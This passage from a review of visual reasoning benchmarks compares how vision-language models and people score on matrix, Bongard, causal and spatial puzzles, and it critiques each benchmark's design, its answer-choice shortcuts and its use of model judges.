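| Best network on each test | 66.3 | 73.3 | 63.9–65.4 |
| People who skimmed the instructions | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 |
| People who followed them carefully | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 |

WReN reached 78.7% on its training problems, so it had learned to solve those but had learned little that helped with new ones. The gap between people and the best networks is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Only 12 people took part, and on abstract attributes, those who skimmed the instructions scored only six or seven points higher than the best networks.

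Bongard-LOGO has far more concepts than PGM has triples. The number of concepts is usually given as 627, but each free-form or basic problem has its own concept and each abstract concept has 20 problems, so there are 3,600 free-form, 4,000 basic and 220 abstract concepts, or 7,820 in total. These are concepts of shape, however, and the solver always does the same thing with them. Size, position and orientation never matter. Nie and colleagues therefore present the collection as a complement to matrices, which are about relations.

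The generator records exactly how it drew each shape, but that record doesn't determine how a person should interpret the shape. For example, two crossing lines count as two straight lines in one problem, but in another the crossing splits them into more than two segments.

Later collections replaced the drawings with photographs or realistic generated images. Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Bongard-RWR+*, list the number of problems and concepts in each:

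| Collection | Pictures | Problems | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard's problems and later additions | Drawings | 394 | 388 |
| Bongard-LOGO | Drawings | 12,000 | 627 |
| Bongard HOI | Photographs | 53,000 | 242 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | Photographs | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Bongard-RWR | Photographs | 60 | 55 |
| Bongard-RWR+ | Generated | 5,400 | 49 |

The largest collection covers fewer concepts than the problems people have made by hand in Bongard's format. The last two rows show this more clearly. Pawlonka and colleagues had a VLM describe the photographs in Bongard-RWR, a language model write variations on the descriptions, and an image generator turn the variations into new pictures. This produced 90 times as many problems, but the number of concepts fell from 55 to 49 because some were too hard to illustrate.

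The pictures show abstract ideas, such as arrows pointing in the same direction, in realistic scenes. InternVL2.5 picked the right concept 91% of the time from two options but 57% from 16. Two other VLMs got 19% with 16 options, where guessing gives about 6%. Realistic pictures are harder to control because they contain unplanned features. If most of the pictures for "vertical" happen to show trees, "nature" or "green" is also a reasonable answer. People also had to check every generated picture.

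### Finding causes in ACRE

*ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) keeps CLEVR's simple objects but changes the reasoning. It adapts experiments in which young children watched objects being placed on a machine that lights up if at least one of them is a "Blicket". Each of the 30,000 problems shows six trials and asks what the machine would do in four new cases, with on, off and undetermined as the possible answers. The first author, Chi Zhang, also led the work on RAVEN.

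Suppose the trials are:

| Trial | Objects on the machine | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey cube | on |
| 2 | red sphere | off |
| 3 | grey cube, red sphere | on |
| 4 | purple cube, blue cylinder | on |
| 5 | blue cylinder, yellow sphere | off |
| 6 | purple cube, green cylinder | on |

ACRE has four types of query, which could be these:

- **Direct:** The grey cube turns the machine on, as trial 1 shows.
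- **Indirect:** The purple cube also turns it on. Trial 5 rules out the blue cylinder, so the purple cube must have caused the result in trial 4.
- **Screening-off:** The red sphere leaves the machine off. The machine was on in trial 3 only because of the grey cube.
- **Backward-blocking:** The green cylinder is undetermined. The machine was on in its only trial, but the purple cube is enough to explain that.

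A solver that only counts how often an object appears with a lit machine will get screening-off and backward-blocking queries wrong. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a program that does little more than count. It scored 99.3% on indirect queries, 7.2% on screening-off and 1.7% on backward-blocking. Networks built for matrix puzzles did poorly overall. WReN got 40.4% of queries right, where guessing gives 33.3%. The best system, which recognises the objects and then searches for a causal explanation, got 66.3% overall but only 12.0% on backward-blocking.

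ACRE's "undetermined" answer tests whether the solver recognizes when the evidence is insufficient, which matrix puzzles never test because they always have an answer. ACRE keeps almost all of CLEVR's control, but the variety it adds is narrow because the machine follows the same law in all 30,000 problems.

*REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzle generators for language models, includes a text version of ACRE. It can generate new problems on demand, but they aren't necessarily hard. In the published example, the model has to say whether a yellow rubber cylinder would turn the machine on, and the first line of evidence states that one did.

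### Patterns, shapes and layouts in MARVEL

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MARVEL*, widened several things at once. Their 770 puzzles cover six patterns: movement, spatial relationships, quantities, arithmetic, and two- and three-dimensional geometry. They chose these from research on what infants understand about objects, numbers and space. The panels may form a line, two rows, a three-by-three matrix or a group with a shared property, or the solver may have to fold a flat diagram into a solid. (VisualPuzzles and VisuLogic are later collections that also mix many kinds of puzzle.)

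Most of the puzzles come from public websites. Three people filtered them, and the team made 220 more puzzles so that each workable combination of pattern and layout had at least 45.

Thirty people aged 10 to 50 averaged 68.9% on samples of the puzzles. The best of nine models, Claude 3 Opus, scored 28.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Jiang and colleagues also asked the models to count the panels in the question, in the choices and in total. Claude 3 Opus got all three counts right for only 44.9% of puzzles. Because the 2024 models scored so close to chance, their results gave almost no evidence about which patterns are harder for a VLM, so the extra variety could be of little use.

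MARVEL has no generator, so leaked puzzles are hard to replace, and models may have seen the public ones in training. It also has few puzzles of each kind. For a kind with 45 puzzles, a score near 25% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. PGM gives very precise scores but covers very few kinds of puzzle.

### Natural images in VisRes Bench

*VisRes Bench* (Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) has about 19,000 four-choice puzzles built from real images. In Level 1, the solver must find the patch that fills a hole in a picture, or match a picture that is 50% or 80% covered. Level 2 uses three-by-three grids with a rule on one attribute (colour, count or orientation). Level 3 has rules on several attributes. Some rules link the attributes, so that a particular count always goes with a particular colour, and others follow a spiral through the grid.

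The scores are in percent, where guessing gives 25%:

| Level | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: completing pictures | 31.1 | 33.3 | 90.4 |
| 2: one attribute | 49.8 | 62.3 | not reported |
| 3: several attributes | 34.4 | 33.7 | not reported |

Both models scored at least 96% when every panel in a row had the same colour, but below 27% when every panel had the same orientation.

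Some of this gap may come from how the team labelled the images. For colour, they used the search term that had found each image as its label and kept the image only if GPT-5 gave the same colour, which removed pictures whose colours GPT-5 misreads. A program that draws its own pictures doesn't need this filter. Models were too unreliable to label orientation, so people labelled 10,000 images by hand, and the hard ones stayed in.

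The main results also come from prompts that told the models which attribute to look at and, where relevant, what type of rule to expect, which removes part of the work of a matrix puzzle. The scores aren't very stable either. GPT-5 got 45.2% on Level 1 in a separate test of image resolution, 14 points more than in the main results.

VisRes Bench mostly increases the variety of the images. Its Level 2 rules are close to those in Carpenter and colleagues' catalogue, so a photograph of three red mugs replaces three grey circles, but the relation stays the same.

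Natural images don't always make a puzzle harder. In *VRIQ*, models below the 2026 frontier averaged 26.8% on abstract puzzles and 41.3% on puzzles with natural images, perhaps because familiar objects are easier for a VLM to recognise and name. By contrast, all ten models in *MarrBench* (2026) scored lower on real images than on generated ones, and the top model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 40.8 out of 100 on the real ones. But *MarrBench* uses classic computer vision problems, such as tracing the outlines of glands, and its real and generated images belong to different tasks.

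### Drawing the answer

Choosing an answer is easier than producing one, and answer choices can leak information, as happened with RAVEN. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) offers 6,000 generated puzzles in two forms, one where the solver draws the solution and one where the solver picks it from five pictures. The ten tasks include mazes, matrices, logic grids, colouring the points of a network, and deciding whether a tangled loop is knotted.

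A program checks each drawing. For a maze, it finds the blue pixels, works out which cells they cross, and checks that the path starts and ends in the right places, stays out of the walls and has no gaps. For a network, it samples the colour of each point and accepts any colouring in which no two connected points match.

For matrices, the program measures the drawing's structural similarity to the official answer, with identical pictures scoring 1. The drawing needs at least 0.997 to pass, so a model could find every rule and still fail by drawing a shape slightly out of place. For reconstructing a solid from three flat views, the threshold is 0.99999. Comparing the drawing with one official answer is a more serious problem here, because several solids can fit the same views in the harder puzzles, and a correct drawing of a different solid would fail.

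The multiple-choice form seems to repeat RAVEN's mistake of letting solvers find the answer from the choices alone. Each of the four wrong answers to a matrix changes a different attribute of the right answer (shape, colour, rotation or count), so the right answer is the one with the most common value of every attribute. In the knot task, all four wrong choices give the opposite answer, so the right one is the odd one out. Medeiros reports no scores for models or people, so it is unknown how much these flaws matter in practice.

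Zhao, Song and Wang (2026), in *GenPuzzle*, tested three image generators on 2,005 problems in 12 categories, each with equal weight in the total. The model has to edit the puzzle image so that it shows the solution and leave everything else unchanged. Zhao and colleagues mark the drawings in four ways:

| Type of puzzle | How they mark it |
|---|---|
| Sudoku, nonograms | Copy the drawing into a grid of symbols, then check it with a program |
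| Patterns, spatial construction, mazes, tangrams | An AI judge gives 0, 1, 2 or 3 points |
| Board games, projections, visual proofs | An AI judge scores five aspects, for a total of 100 |
| Matchstick equations | Full marks if every condition holds, otherwise zero |

To choose the judge, they scored the drawings themselves and compared three VLMs' scores with their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro was closest, with an average error of 5.7 points across the 36 combinations of generator and category. Qwen3-VL was off by 23.6 points, and its scores were far too high.

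The best generator, Seedream 5.0 Pro, scored 40.6 out of 100, followed by Nano Banana 2.0 with 32.4 and GPT Image 2 with 29.4. Seedream scored 96.2 on four-by-four Sudoku but 30.9 on completing patterns, 10.7 on matchsticks and 2.1 on spatial construction. Its matchstick drawings could fail even when the equation was true, for instance because the model had added or removed a stick.

Partial credit makes some of these scores hard to interpret. Seedream's 33.3 on the easiest mazes could mean that it solved a third of them perfectly, or that every drawing got one point out of three. A low score can also reflect poor drawing rather than poor reasoning, a problem Pekar and colleagues also had with drawn matrix panels. A judge that is accurate on average can still misread a thin path or a small symbol, so Zhao and colleagues rely on it to rank the generators but have a person check doubtful drawings.

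## Matrix puzzles given to vision-language models without training

To give a matrix puzzle to a VLM, a tester needs only a picture of it and a short instruction. For puzzles from the high-IQ society Mensa, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We from Intelligent Visual Deductive Reasoning?*, told the model that it would see a grid of nine boxes with one empty, and asked which of six shapes, labelled A to F, completed the pattern. (This team works at Apple. Its first author, Yizhe Zhang, is not the Chi Zhang who led the work on RAVEN.)

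The tester still has to divide the puzzle into pictures and words, and each arrangement changes the task:

| What the model receives | What this changes |
|---|---|
| One picture with the grid and all the choices | Each panel gets few visual tokens, and the model has to keep neighbouring panels apart |
| The grid in one picture, each choice in its own | The choices are easier to tell apart, but the model has to compare across pictures |
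| The whole puzzle, plus every panel cut out separately | The model can check its reading of the grid panel by panel |
| The grid as a picture, the choices in words | The model no longer has to see the choices, but depends on the descriptions |
| A solved example before the puzzle | The model learns what kind of answer to give, but has another grid to read |

On 60 RAVEN puzzles, GPT-4V scored 7.4% when given a single picture of the puzzle and 21.2% when also given each panel as a separate image. Guessing would score 12.5%. When GPT-4V described a whole grid, it often blended neighbouring panels, for example by describing an empty triangle as containing the cross from the circle beside it. Separate panels reduced these errors, but the prompt also changed, so the panels may not account for the whole gain.

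Even the order of the picture and the instruction can affect a model's score. Gemini Pro solved an average of 2.3 out of 34 Mensa puzzles when the picture came first and 5.4 when the instruction came first, both below the 5.7 expected from guessing. The other models showed no such effect.

### Near chance in 2024

The Apple study was one of the first systematic tests of VLMs on matrices. It used the 34 Mensa puzzles, 66 from the website IntelligenceTest, and 140 newly generated RAVEN puzzles, 20 for each layout. The scores are in percent, averaged over ten runs:

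| Model | Mensa | IntelligenceTest | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini Pro | 15 | 18 | 11 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 23 | 9 | 10 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 22 | 11 | 10 |
| Guessing | 17 | 17 | 12.5 |

GPT-4V scored 24% on Mensa, which is two or three more right answers than guessing would give. People's success rates on individual IntelligenceTest questions ranged from 30% to 93.4%.

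The models did no better than chance on the new RAVEN puzzles. If those puzzles kept RAVEN's original kind of answer choices, the models weren't even using the available shortcut of finding the answer from the choices without the grid.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers varied from run to run. They used entropy,

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of runs in which the model chose option i. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 3 if it spreads its answers evenly over eight choices. On RAVEN it was 2.07 for GPT-4V and 0.25 for both LLaVA models. GPT-4V was changing its mind from one run to the next, while LLaVA mostly repeated the same wrong answers. Neither admitted to any doubt, and all the models gave confident reasons for whatever they chose.

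Two methods that help language models with text did little on these puzzles. Putting a solved example in the prompt moved GPT-4V's scores by no more than two points, though accuracy on 20 of the simplest RAVEN puzzles improved slightly with up to four examples. Self-consistency, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer counts, raised GPT-4V's Mensa score from 24% to 31% but lowered its RAVEN score from 12% to 10%. Voting only helps when the right answer is already the model's most common one, which isn't the case when the model is guessing.

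The team then used the test puzzle itself as the solved example, so the model only had to copy the answer. Accuracy was still between 10% and 20%. To investigate, they drew an easy puzzle and ran each version of it ten times. GPT-4V copied the answer every time when both the example and the question were in words, but only twice when the example had a picture and a full written solution and the question was just a picture. It seems to have had trouble recognising that the two pictures were the same, which is a more basic failure than missing a rule.

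Cao, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Visual Cognition Gap between Humans and Multimodal LLMs?*, compared models with people on puzzles psychologists designed. Their collection, MaRs-VQA, has 1,440 three-by-three colour matrices, each with four answer choices, from an item bank for testing adolescents and adults. They gave the models 480 of these, with instructions that described the kinds of rule and attribute to expect, which is more help than people normally get with Raven's test.

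When each choice was shown as a separate picture, GPT-4o scored 30.2% and Claude 3 Opus 20.9%. Guessing would score 25%. Prompting the models to work through the rows, then the choices, then a process of elimination raised these scores to 34.0% and 24.1%. The 659 people who had taken the items, aged 11 to 33, averaged 69.2%, with the youngest group at 61% and the adults at 81%.

### The same puzzle in words

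If a model fails because it can't make out the panels, a description ought to help. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three puzzles of their own, again running each version ten times. GPT-4V's scores are in percent, and every version also included a solved example:

| What GPT-4V received | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Picture and its own description | 50 | 50 | 30 |
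| Picture and a correct description | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Correct description, no picture | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Picture, correct description and the rule | 60 | 70 | 50 |

They concluded that perception was probably the main bottleneck. The results on the medium puzzle support this, but that is only one puzzle. Even with both a correct description and the rule, GPT-4V still failed 30% to 50% of the time, so it also had trouble applying the rule. On the hard puzzle it did worse with words alone than with the picture alone, perhaps because a complicated layout is hard to follow in prose.

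Cao and colleagues kept the grid as a picture and put only the choices into words, using descriptions by GPT-4o:

| Model | MaRs-VQA, choices as pictures | MaRs-VQA, choices in words | RAVEN, choices as pictures | RAVEN, choices in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.9 | 33.8 | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o | 30.2 | 37.4 | 19.2 | 38.8 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Text descriptions raised scores in every case, and GPT-4o's RAVEN score doubled. Some of the RAVEN gain may come from the old flaw in that dataset's answer choices, because the most common shape or shade is much easier to find in a list of descriptions than in eight small pictures.

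NeuroCognition, a newer benchmark from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), adapts three psychological tests for models, including Raven's matrices. The matrices come in picture and text versions, but the two use different puzzles, so comparing their scores may not directly measure the difference between pictures and text. The picture version has 140 RAVEN puzzles, each in a single image with its eight choices. The text version has 200 grids of character strings. A rule might make the strings two characters longer at each step along a row, or require the first character to be a digit. The model either picks from eight strings or writes its own, and a program accepts any string that obeys the rules.

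The scores are in percent:

| Model | Strings, choosing | Strings, writing | Pictures, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5 | 46.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5 | 57.0 | 49.3 |
| GLM 4.6V | 32.0 | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| GLM 4.5V | 3.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 |

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models are stronger in text. This holds for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the last three models did slightly better with pictures than when choosing strings. More importantly, the two versions are different puzzles. A string puzzle has two main rules, often about things like the number of vowels, while a RAVEN puzzle has four or eight rules about shapes. GPT-5's 26-point gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using pictures instead of text.

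The string version's wrong choices are also altered copies of the right answer, so a model may be able to identify the answer from the choices alone, as in RAVEN. When Haznitrama and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, scores for choosing strings rose from 52.5% to 69.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 3.5% to 46.0% for GLM 4.5V. They suggest that long reasoning makes models overcomplicate the problem. But GLM 4.5V still couldn't write a single correct string, so it's doubtful that it had found the rules. It may have been picking the most typical choice. Its original 3.5%, well below chance, also suggests that with reasoning on it often reached its token limit before answering, as two other models in the study did. The scores for writing a string are better evidence of whether a model found the rules, because there are no choices to exploit.

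RAVEN's grid layouts contain many objects, which made them hard for trained networks such as SRAN and RAISE. But when Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten VLMs the puzzles as pictures, the models did no worse on the 2×2 and 3×3 grids (about 30% on average) than on puzzles with a single object in the centre (about 29%). They averaged about 22% on layouts with two components, which have eight rules instead of four. The number of rules may therefore affect VLMs more than the number of objects, although 20 puzzles per layout is a small sample.

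Giving models a list of possible patterns made no significant difference, and GPT-5's score on puzzles shown as pictures went from 27.9% to 25.7%. In Lösche's experiment, a short lesson in the rules clearly helped school pupils. Haznitrama and colleagues take the models' result as a sign that many models lack core abstract reasoning. For pictures, a simpler possible explanation is that knowing the rules is little use to a model that misreads the panels. In one puzzle, GPT-5 based its answer on a large black triangle that wasn't there.

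Across the ten models, picture scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average score on 11 standard AI benchmarks. Unlike the correlations found among people, this result does not support treating a matrix score as a measure of general ability, though ten models are too few to settle the question.

### Good explanations with wrong answers

In *IQBench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) graded models' explanations as well as their answers. The 500 questions are split evenly across ten topics. Only some topics, such as figure series, resemble matrix puzzles, and others include anagrams and syllogisms. To make guessing harder, they gave no answer choices for 390 of the questions. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each explanation with a reference solution and marked it right or wrong.

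The best model, o4-mini, answered 60% of the figure-series questions correctly, but the judge accepted 90% of its explanations. In one example with a two-by-three grid, it correctly recognized that the figures were mirror images but chose F instead of A, presumably because it misread the choices. The gap was wider on three-dimensional puzzles, where it answered 34% correctly and the judge accepted 82% of its explanations.

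Three experts checked 100 of o4-mini's responses. They accepted 68% of the explanations on average, against the judge's 70%, and Pham and colleagues call the judge a reliable stand-in for people. The averages do agree, but the experts accepted only 23% of the explanations on three-dimensional puzzles. The judge never saw the pictures, so it had no way to notice a sensible-sounding explanation of something that wasn't there. For figure series the experts accepted 86%, so in that topic the gap between explanations and answers looks real. (They saw only about ten responses per topic, though, and on one kind of anagram one expert accepted 90% while another accepted none.)

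### Fine-tuning on puzzles in Turkish

Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, tested models without training them, then trained two of them. They combined two IQ-type sources, MM-IQ and practice questions for BİLSEM (Turkey's centres for gifted pupils), with two collections of visual puzzles, PuzzleVQA and VisualPuzzles. A typical PuzzleVQA item shows a hexagon cut into coloured parts with a number in each, and the solver has to notice that parts of the same colour add up to 11. The researchers translated the English questions into Turkish and put each question, its picture and its answer choices into one image.

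For training, Gemini 3 Pro wrote step-by-step solutions, with the right answer supplied. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B then learned to imitate them. The table gives scores in percent for the three sources with published results:

| Model and training data | PuzzleVQA | BİLSEM | VisualPuzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 34 | 24 | 16 |
| Trained on PuzzleVQA and MM-IQ | 72 | 27 | 22 |
| Trained on PuzzleVQA, MM-IQ and VisualPuzzles | 38 | 32 | 28 |
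| GPT-5.2, untrained | 66 | 60 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 84 | 64 | 46 |

Sule and colleagues report that the best mixture raised overall accuracy from 24.7% to 48.8%, and say this shows that models can genuinely learn logical deduction. The 24.7% is the average of the three scores in the first row, but the same average for the second row is 40.2%. The 48.8% probably includes MM-IQ, whose questions the model had also trained on. Most of the improvement is on PuzzleVQA, which supplied much of the training data. On BİLSEM, which did not, the model gained less than three points, so it seems mainly to have learned PuzzleVQA's patterns.

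Adding VisualPuzzles to the mixture cut the PuzzleVQA score from 72% to 38%, though it helped a little elsewhere. The mixture that worked best for Qwen lowered Gemma 3 12B's overall accuracy from 26% to 24%.

Adding solutions from a weaker model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, to the best mixture did more damage, lowering overall accuracy from 48.8% to 32.3%. The trained model left 42% of its outputs empty, up from 1%, and 52% contained repetition, often of the same half-formed rule. Removing solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy further, to 27.0%. Generating two extra solutions for each problem before filtering raised it to 40.5%. The problem therefore lay at least partly in how the solutions were written, including those that reached the right answer.

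A comparison of the two teacher models supports the same conclusion. On PuzzleVQA, Qwen3-VL-Flash reached the right answer 89% of the time, but a judge model scored its reasoning only 50 out of 100 for logical consistency. Gemini 3 Pro got every answer right and scored 90. These were probably the solutions written for training, in which case both models had been given the answer and Qwen3-VL-Flash often worked backwards from it with faulty reasoning. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may be biased towards the style of Gemini 3 Pro, which is from the same model family.

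### Scores on matrices in 2026

The strongest models now do far better than those of 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.1% on the 141 abstract matrices in *VRIQ*, compared with 88.3% for people. Because there are so few puzzles, the model's score has a margin of error of six or seven points. The model also did better on matrices than on most of the benchmark's other abstract puzzles, since none of the three frontier models tested averaged more than 70.9% across all five types. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the eight-point gap may be out of date.

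## Puzzle collections for multi-step and spatial reasoning

Besides matrices, visual puzzles include ones that take many steps to solve and ones that require the solver to imagine how an object would look when folded or turned. Since 2024, researchers have assembled several large collections of such puzzles, and VLMs have caught up with people much faster on some than on others.

### Simple patterns in PuzzleVQA

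*PuzzleVQA* (Chia, Toh and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,000 puzzles based on simple patterns, made by a program that filled in each of 20 hand-written templates 100 times. Four categories each cover one concept (numbers, colours, shapes or size), and six combine two. Most puzzles have four answer choices, but those about size have three.

One picture shows a hexagon cut into six triangles. In order around the hexagon, they are green, orange, a question mark, green, orange and blue. Opposite triangles have the same colour, and the question mark is opposite the blue triangle, so the missing colour is blue. GPT-4V chose green. It described orange, green and blue as appearing twice each, although only one triangle was blue.

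Chia and colleagues wanted puzzles that need no specialist knowledge and have answers that are certain to be right, so they had a program work them out. The program never puts orange and yellow in the same hexagon, because the two colors are hard to tell apart.

A solver can get every hexagon puzzle right by counting colours, without noticing which triangles are opposite each other. The template always uses three colours twice each, so the missing colour is the one that appears only once.

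Twenty-three university students averaged 91.6% on samples of 40 puzzles. GPT-4V scored 47.5% on the same samples, where guessing gives about 27%.

### Rules and search in AlgoPuzzleVQA

*Are Language Models Puzzle Prodigies?* (Ghosal, Toh and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlgoPuzzleVQA, which has 100 puzzles in each of 18 families, such as mazes, box pushing, Rubik's cubes and the Tower of Hanoi. Every question includes the full rules, to separate the ability to solve a puzzle from prior knowledge of it. A program draws the picture and finds the answer with a known algorithm. All four authors also worked on PuzzleVQA.

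One picture in the board-tiling family shows a chequered board of six by nine squares with two squares missing. The solver has to say whether 26 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 52. Every domino covers one light square and one dark one, so the task is impossible unless equal numbers of each remain. For boards like these, a mathematical result guarantees that equal numbers are also enough. The solver therefore only needs to check whether the two missing squares had different colours, which avoids the slow work of trying out arrangements. In this picture they did, so the answer is yes.

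Other families require the solver to extract much more information from the picture. One map-colouring puzzle shows 15 regions, ten of them already coloured. The solver must count the ways to colour the other five using four colours, so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. The answer is eight, but a solver who overlooks one short border may get a different number even if they count perfectly.

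Small error rates compound in puzzles with many parts. If a model reads each square of a ten-by-ten maze correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will read the whole maze correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Many of the misread squares, though not all, will affect the route.

Long solutions are also hard in themselves. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on puzzles from SPaRC, a collection in which the solver traces a path through a grid while obeying rules represented by symbols. Every model became less accurate at each higher level of difficulty, even with the coordinates printed in the cells and the symbols written as words.

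### Exam questions in VisualPuzzles and MM-IQ

*VisualPuzzles* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,168 puzzles, each with four answer choices. It includes 224 translated from the logic section of China's civil service examination and 210 taken from textbooks and websites. Others are adapted from existing benchmarks or written around pictures from large image collections.

| Category | Puzzles | What the solver does |
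|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 262 | Applies the rules of a procedure |
| Analogical | 211 | Works out how the members of a pair are related |
| Deductive | 200 | Draws a conclusion from stated facts |
| Inductive | 209 | Finds a general rule in a pattern, as in a matrix |
| Spatial | 286 | Interprets or rearranges positions in space |

In one puzzle, the solver must find the option that matches an arrangement of chairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the chairs as 180 degrees apart, concluded that all four options fit that description, and chose the one with "the cleanest profile view".

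Song and colleagues tried to exclude specialist knowledge from their puzzles. To check, they had GPT-4o list the facts needed for 50 of the puzzles and for 50 questions from MMMU, a popular benchmark of university-level questions with pictures. It listed an average of 1.1 facts per puzzle and 3.9 per MMMU question. Many models could supply more than 90% of the facts for the puzzles, so missing knowledge explains few of their errors.

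They also report that knowledge and accuracy correlate at 0.8 across models on MMMU but only 0.4 on VisualPuzzles. The lower correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because if almost every model knows almost every fact, knowledge varies too little to correlate strongly with accuracy.

Cai, Yang and Hu (2025) took most of the 2,710 puzzles in *MM-IQ* from the same examination. They argue that program-generated sets, including RAVEN, lack diversity. Their puzzles fall into eight kinds, including logical operations, two- and three-dimensional geometry, and movement. One movement puzzle is a matrix with a rule found in neither PGM nor RAVEN. Rotating the first picture in a row 90 degrees clockwise gives the second, and flipping the second gives the third. In one geometry puzzle, the solver must choose the correct top view of a solid, with hidden edges shown as dotted lines.

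The puzzles were meant to exclude language and specialist knowledge, as IQ tests try to do. A few still depend on knowledge. In one grid, the first row has a hat, roller skates and gloves, and the second has a radio, a gramophone and a television, so the solver has to recognise the objects and know what people use them for. GPT-4o got 50% of these "concrete object" puzzles right, and between 25% and 29% of every other kind. They make up less than 2% of the collection, so the 50% figure is imprecise, but it fits the idea that models of the time did better on puzzles where knowledge helps.

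People averaged 51.3% on MM-IQ, and the best model in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 27.5%. MM-IQ and VisualPuzzles share a source and may share some puzzles, so similar results on both are not fully independent evidence.

### Folding a cube

Spatial puzzles require something that ordinary matrices don't. Take this flat pattern, which folds into a cube with the symbols on the outside:

| | | | |
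|---|---|---|---|
| | star | | |
| circle | square | triangle | cross |
| | moon | | |

Only one of these views of the finished cube is possible:

| View | Top | Front | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | star | square | cross |
| B | star | triangle | square |
| C | star | triangle | cross |
| D | moon | square | star |

The solver can keep the square at the front and fold the circle back to form the left side and the triangle back to form the right side. The cross, which is attached to the triangle, becomes the back. The star becomes the top and the moon becomes the bottom.

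This gives three pairs of opposite sides: square and cross, circle and triangle, and star and moon. Nobody can see two opposite sides of a cube at once, so A and D are impossible.

In both B and C, the three sides do meet at a corner, so the solver has to check their order. Someone who starts at the square and walks round the cube to the right passes the triangle, the cross and then the circle. When the triangle is in front, the cross must be on the right and the square on the left, so C is the answer and B is a mirror image of a real view.

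In our earlier matrix of circles, the solver could read every number and colour directly from the panels. Here the picture doesn't show where any symbol ends up, so the solver has to work out six positions, keep them consistent and then change viewpoint. A list of which sides touch is not enough to find the answer, because B matches that list and is still wrong. If the symbols were arrows, the solver would also have to track which way each one pointed.

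Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page describes a benchmark of 1,180 generated questions on spatial reasoning. The questions cover folding, rotation, motion and inferring what the inside of an object looks like. People score about 82%.

### Pictures that are hard to describe

*VisuLogic* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) targets a different shortcut, in which a VLM turns a picture into words and then reasons about the words alone. A good score may then reflect language ability more than vision. Many of the benchmark's 1,000 four-choice puzzles, gathered from public websites, depend on details that a description easily leaves out, such as symmetry or a small rotation.

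| Category | Share of puzzles | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 35.3% | The number of points, lines, angles or other elements |
| Spatial | 23.1% | Folding, unfolding and rebuilding solids from flat figures |
| Position | 13.6% | Shifts, rotations and reflections |
| Other | 10.8% | Letters and special symbols |
| Style | 9.0% | Overlaying, subtracting and comparing shapes |
| Attribute | 8.2% | Symmetry, curvature, and whether shapes are open or closed |

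To test whether text descriptions were enough to solve the puzzles, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each picture and gave the descriptions to eight text-only models. These models scored between 22.8% and 28.0%, while guessing would score 24.9%. The researchers conclude that reasoning about text cannot solve the puzzles.

That conclusion goes too far. The VLMs that were given the pictures did no better (the best scored 28.1%), so the experiment could hardly have shown an advantage for vision. GPT-4o, which wrote the descriptions, scored only 26.3% on the puzzles. Its descriptions were clearly not good enough to solve the puzzles from, but better ones might be; the cube puzzle above, for example, is written entirely in words.

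VisuLogic is also hard for people. A hundred graduate students in science and engineering had two to five minutes for each question and averaged 51.4%.

Training on 4,296 similar puzzles, with a reward for each right answer, raised one open model's score from 25.5% to 31.1%. That was higher than any model in the study scored without this training, but still 20 points below the students' score.

### How fast scores rose

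*Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) compiled results on four of these collections in November 2026. The model scores below were obtained without Vis2State, a set-up that lets a model inspect the image with tools and run programs. The human scores come from the teams that built the collections, and the one for VisualPuzzles is the median of 70 volunteers. All scores are in percent.

| Collection | Guessing | GPT-4V or GPT-4o | o3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro | People |
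|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuzzleVQA | 27 | 45.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 91.6 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 26 | 30.3 | 62.3 | 82.3 | 81.3 | not reported |
| VisualPuzzles | 25 | 41.3 | 54.0 | 61.6 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| VisuLogic | 25 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 35.5 | 44.8 | 51.4 |

(The first two rows are for GPT-4V and Gemini 3 Pro, and the last two for GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

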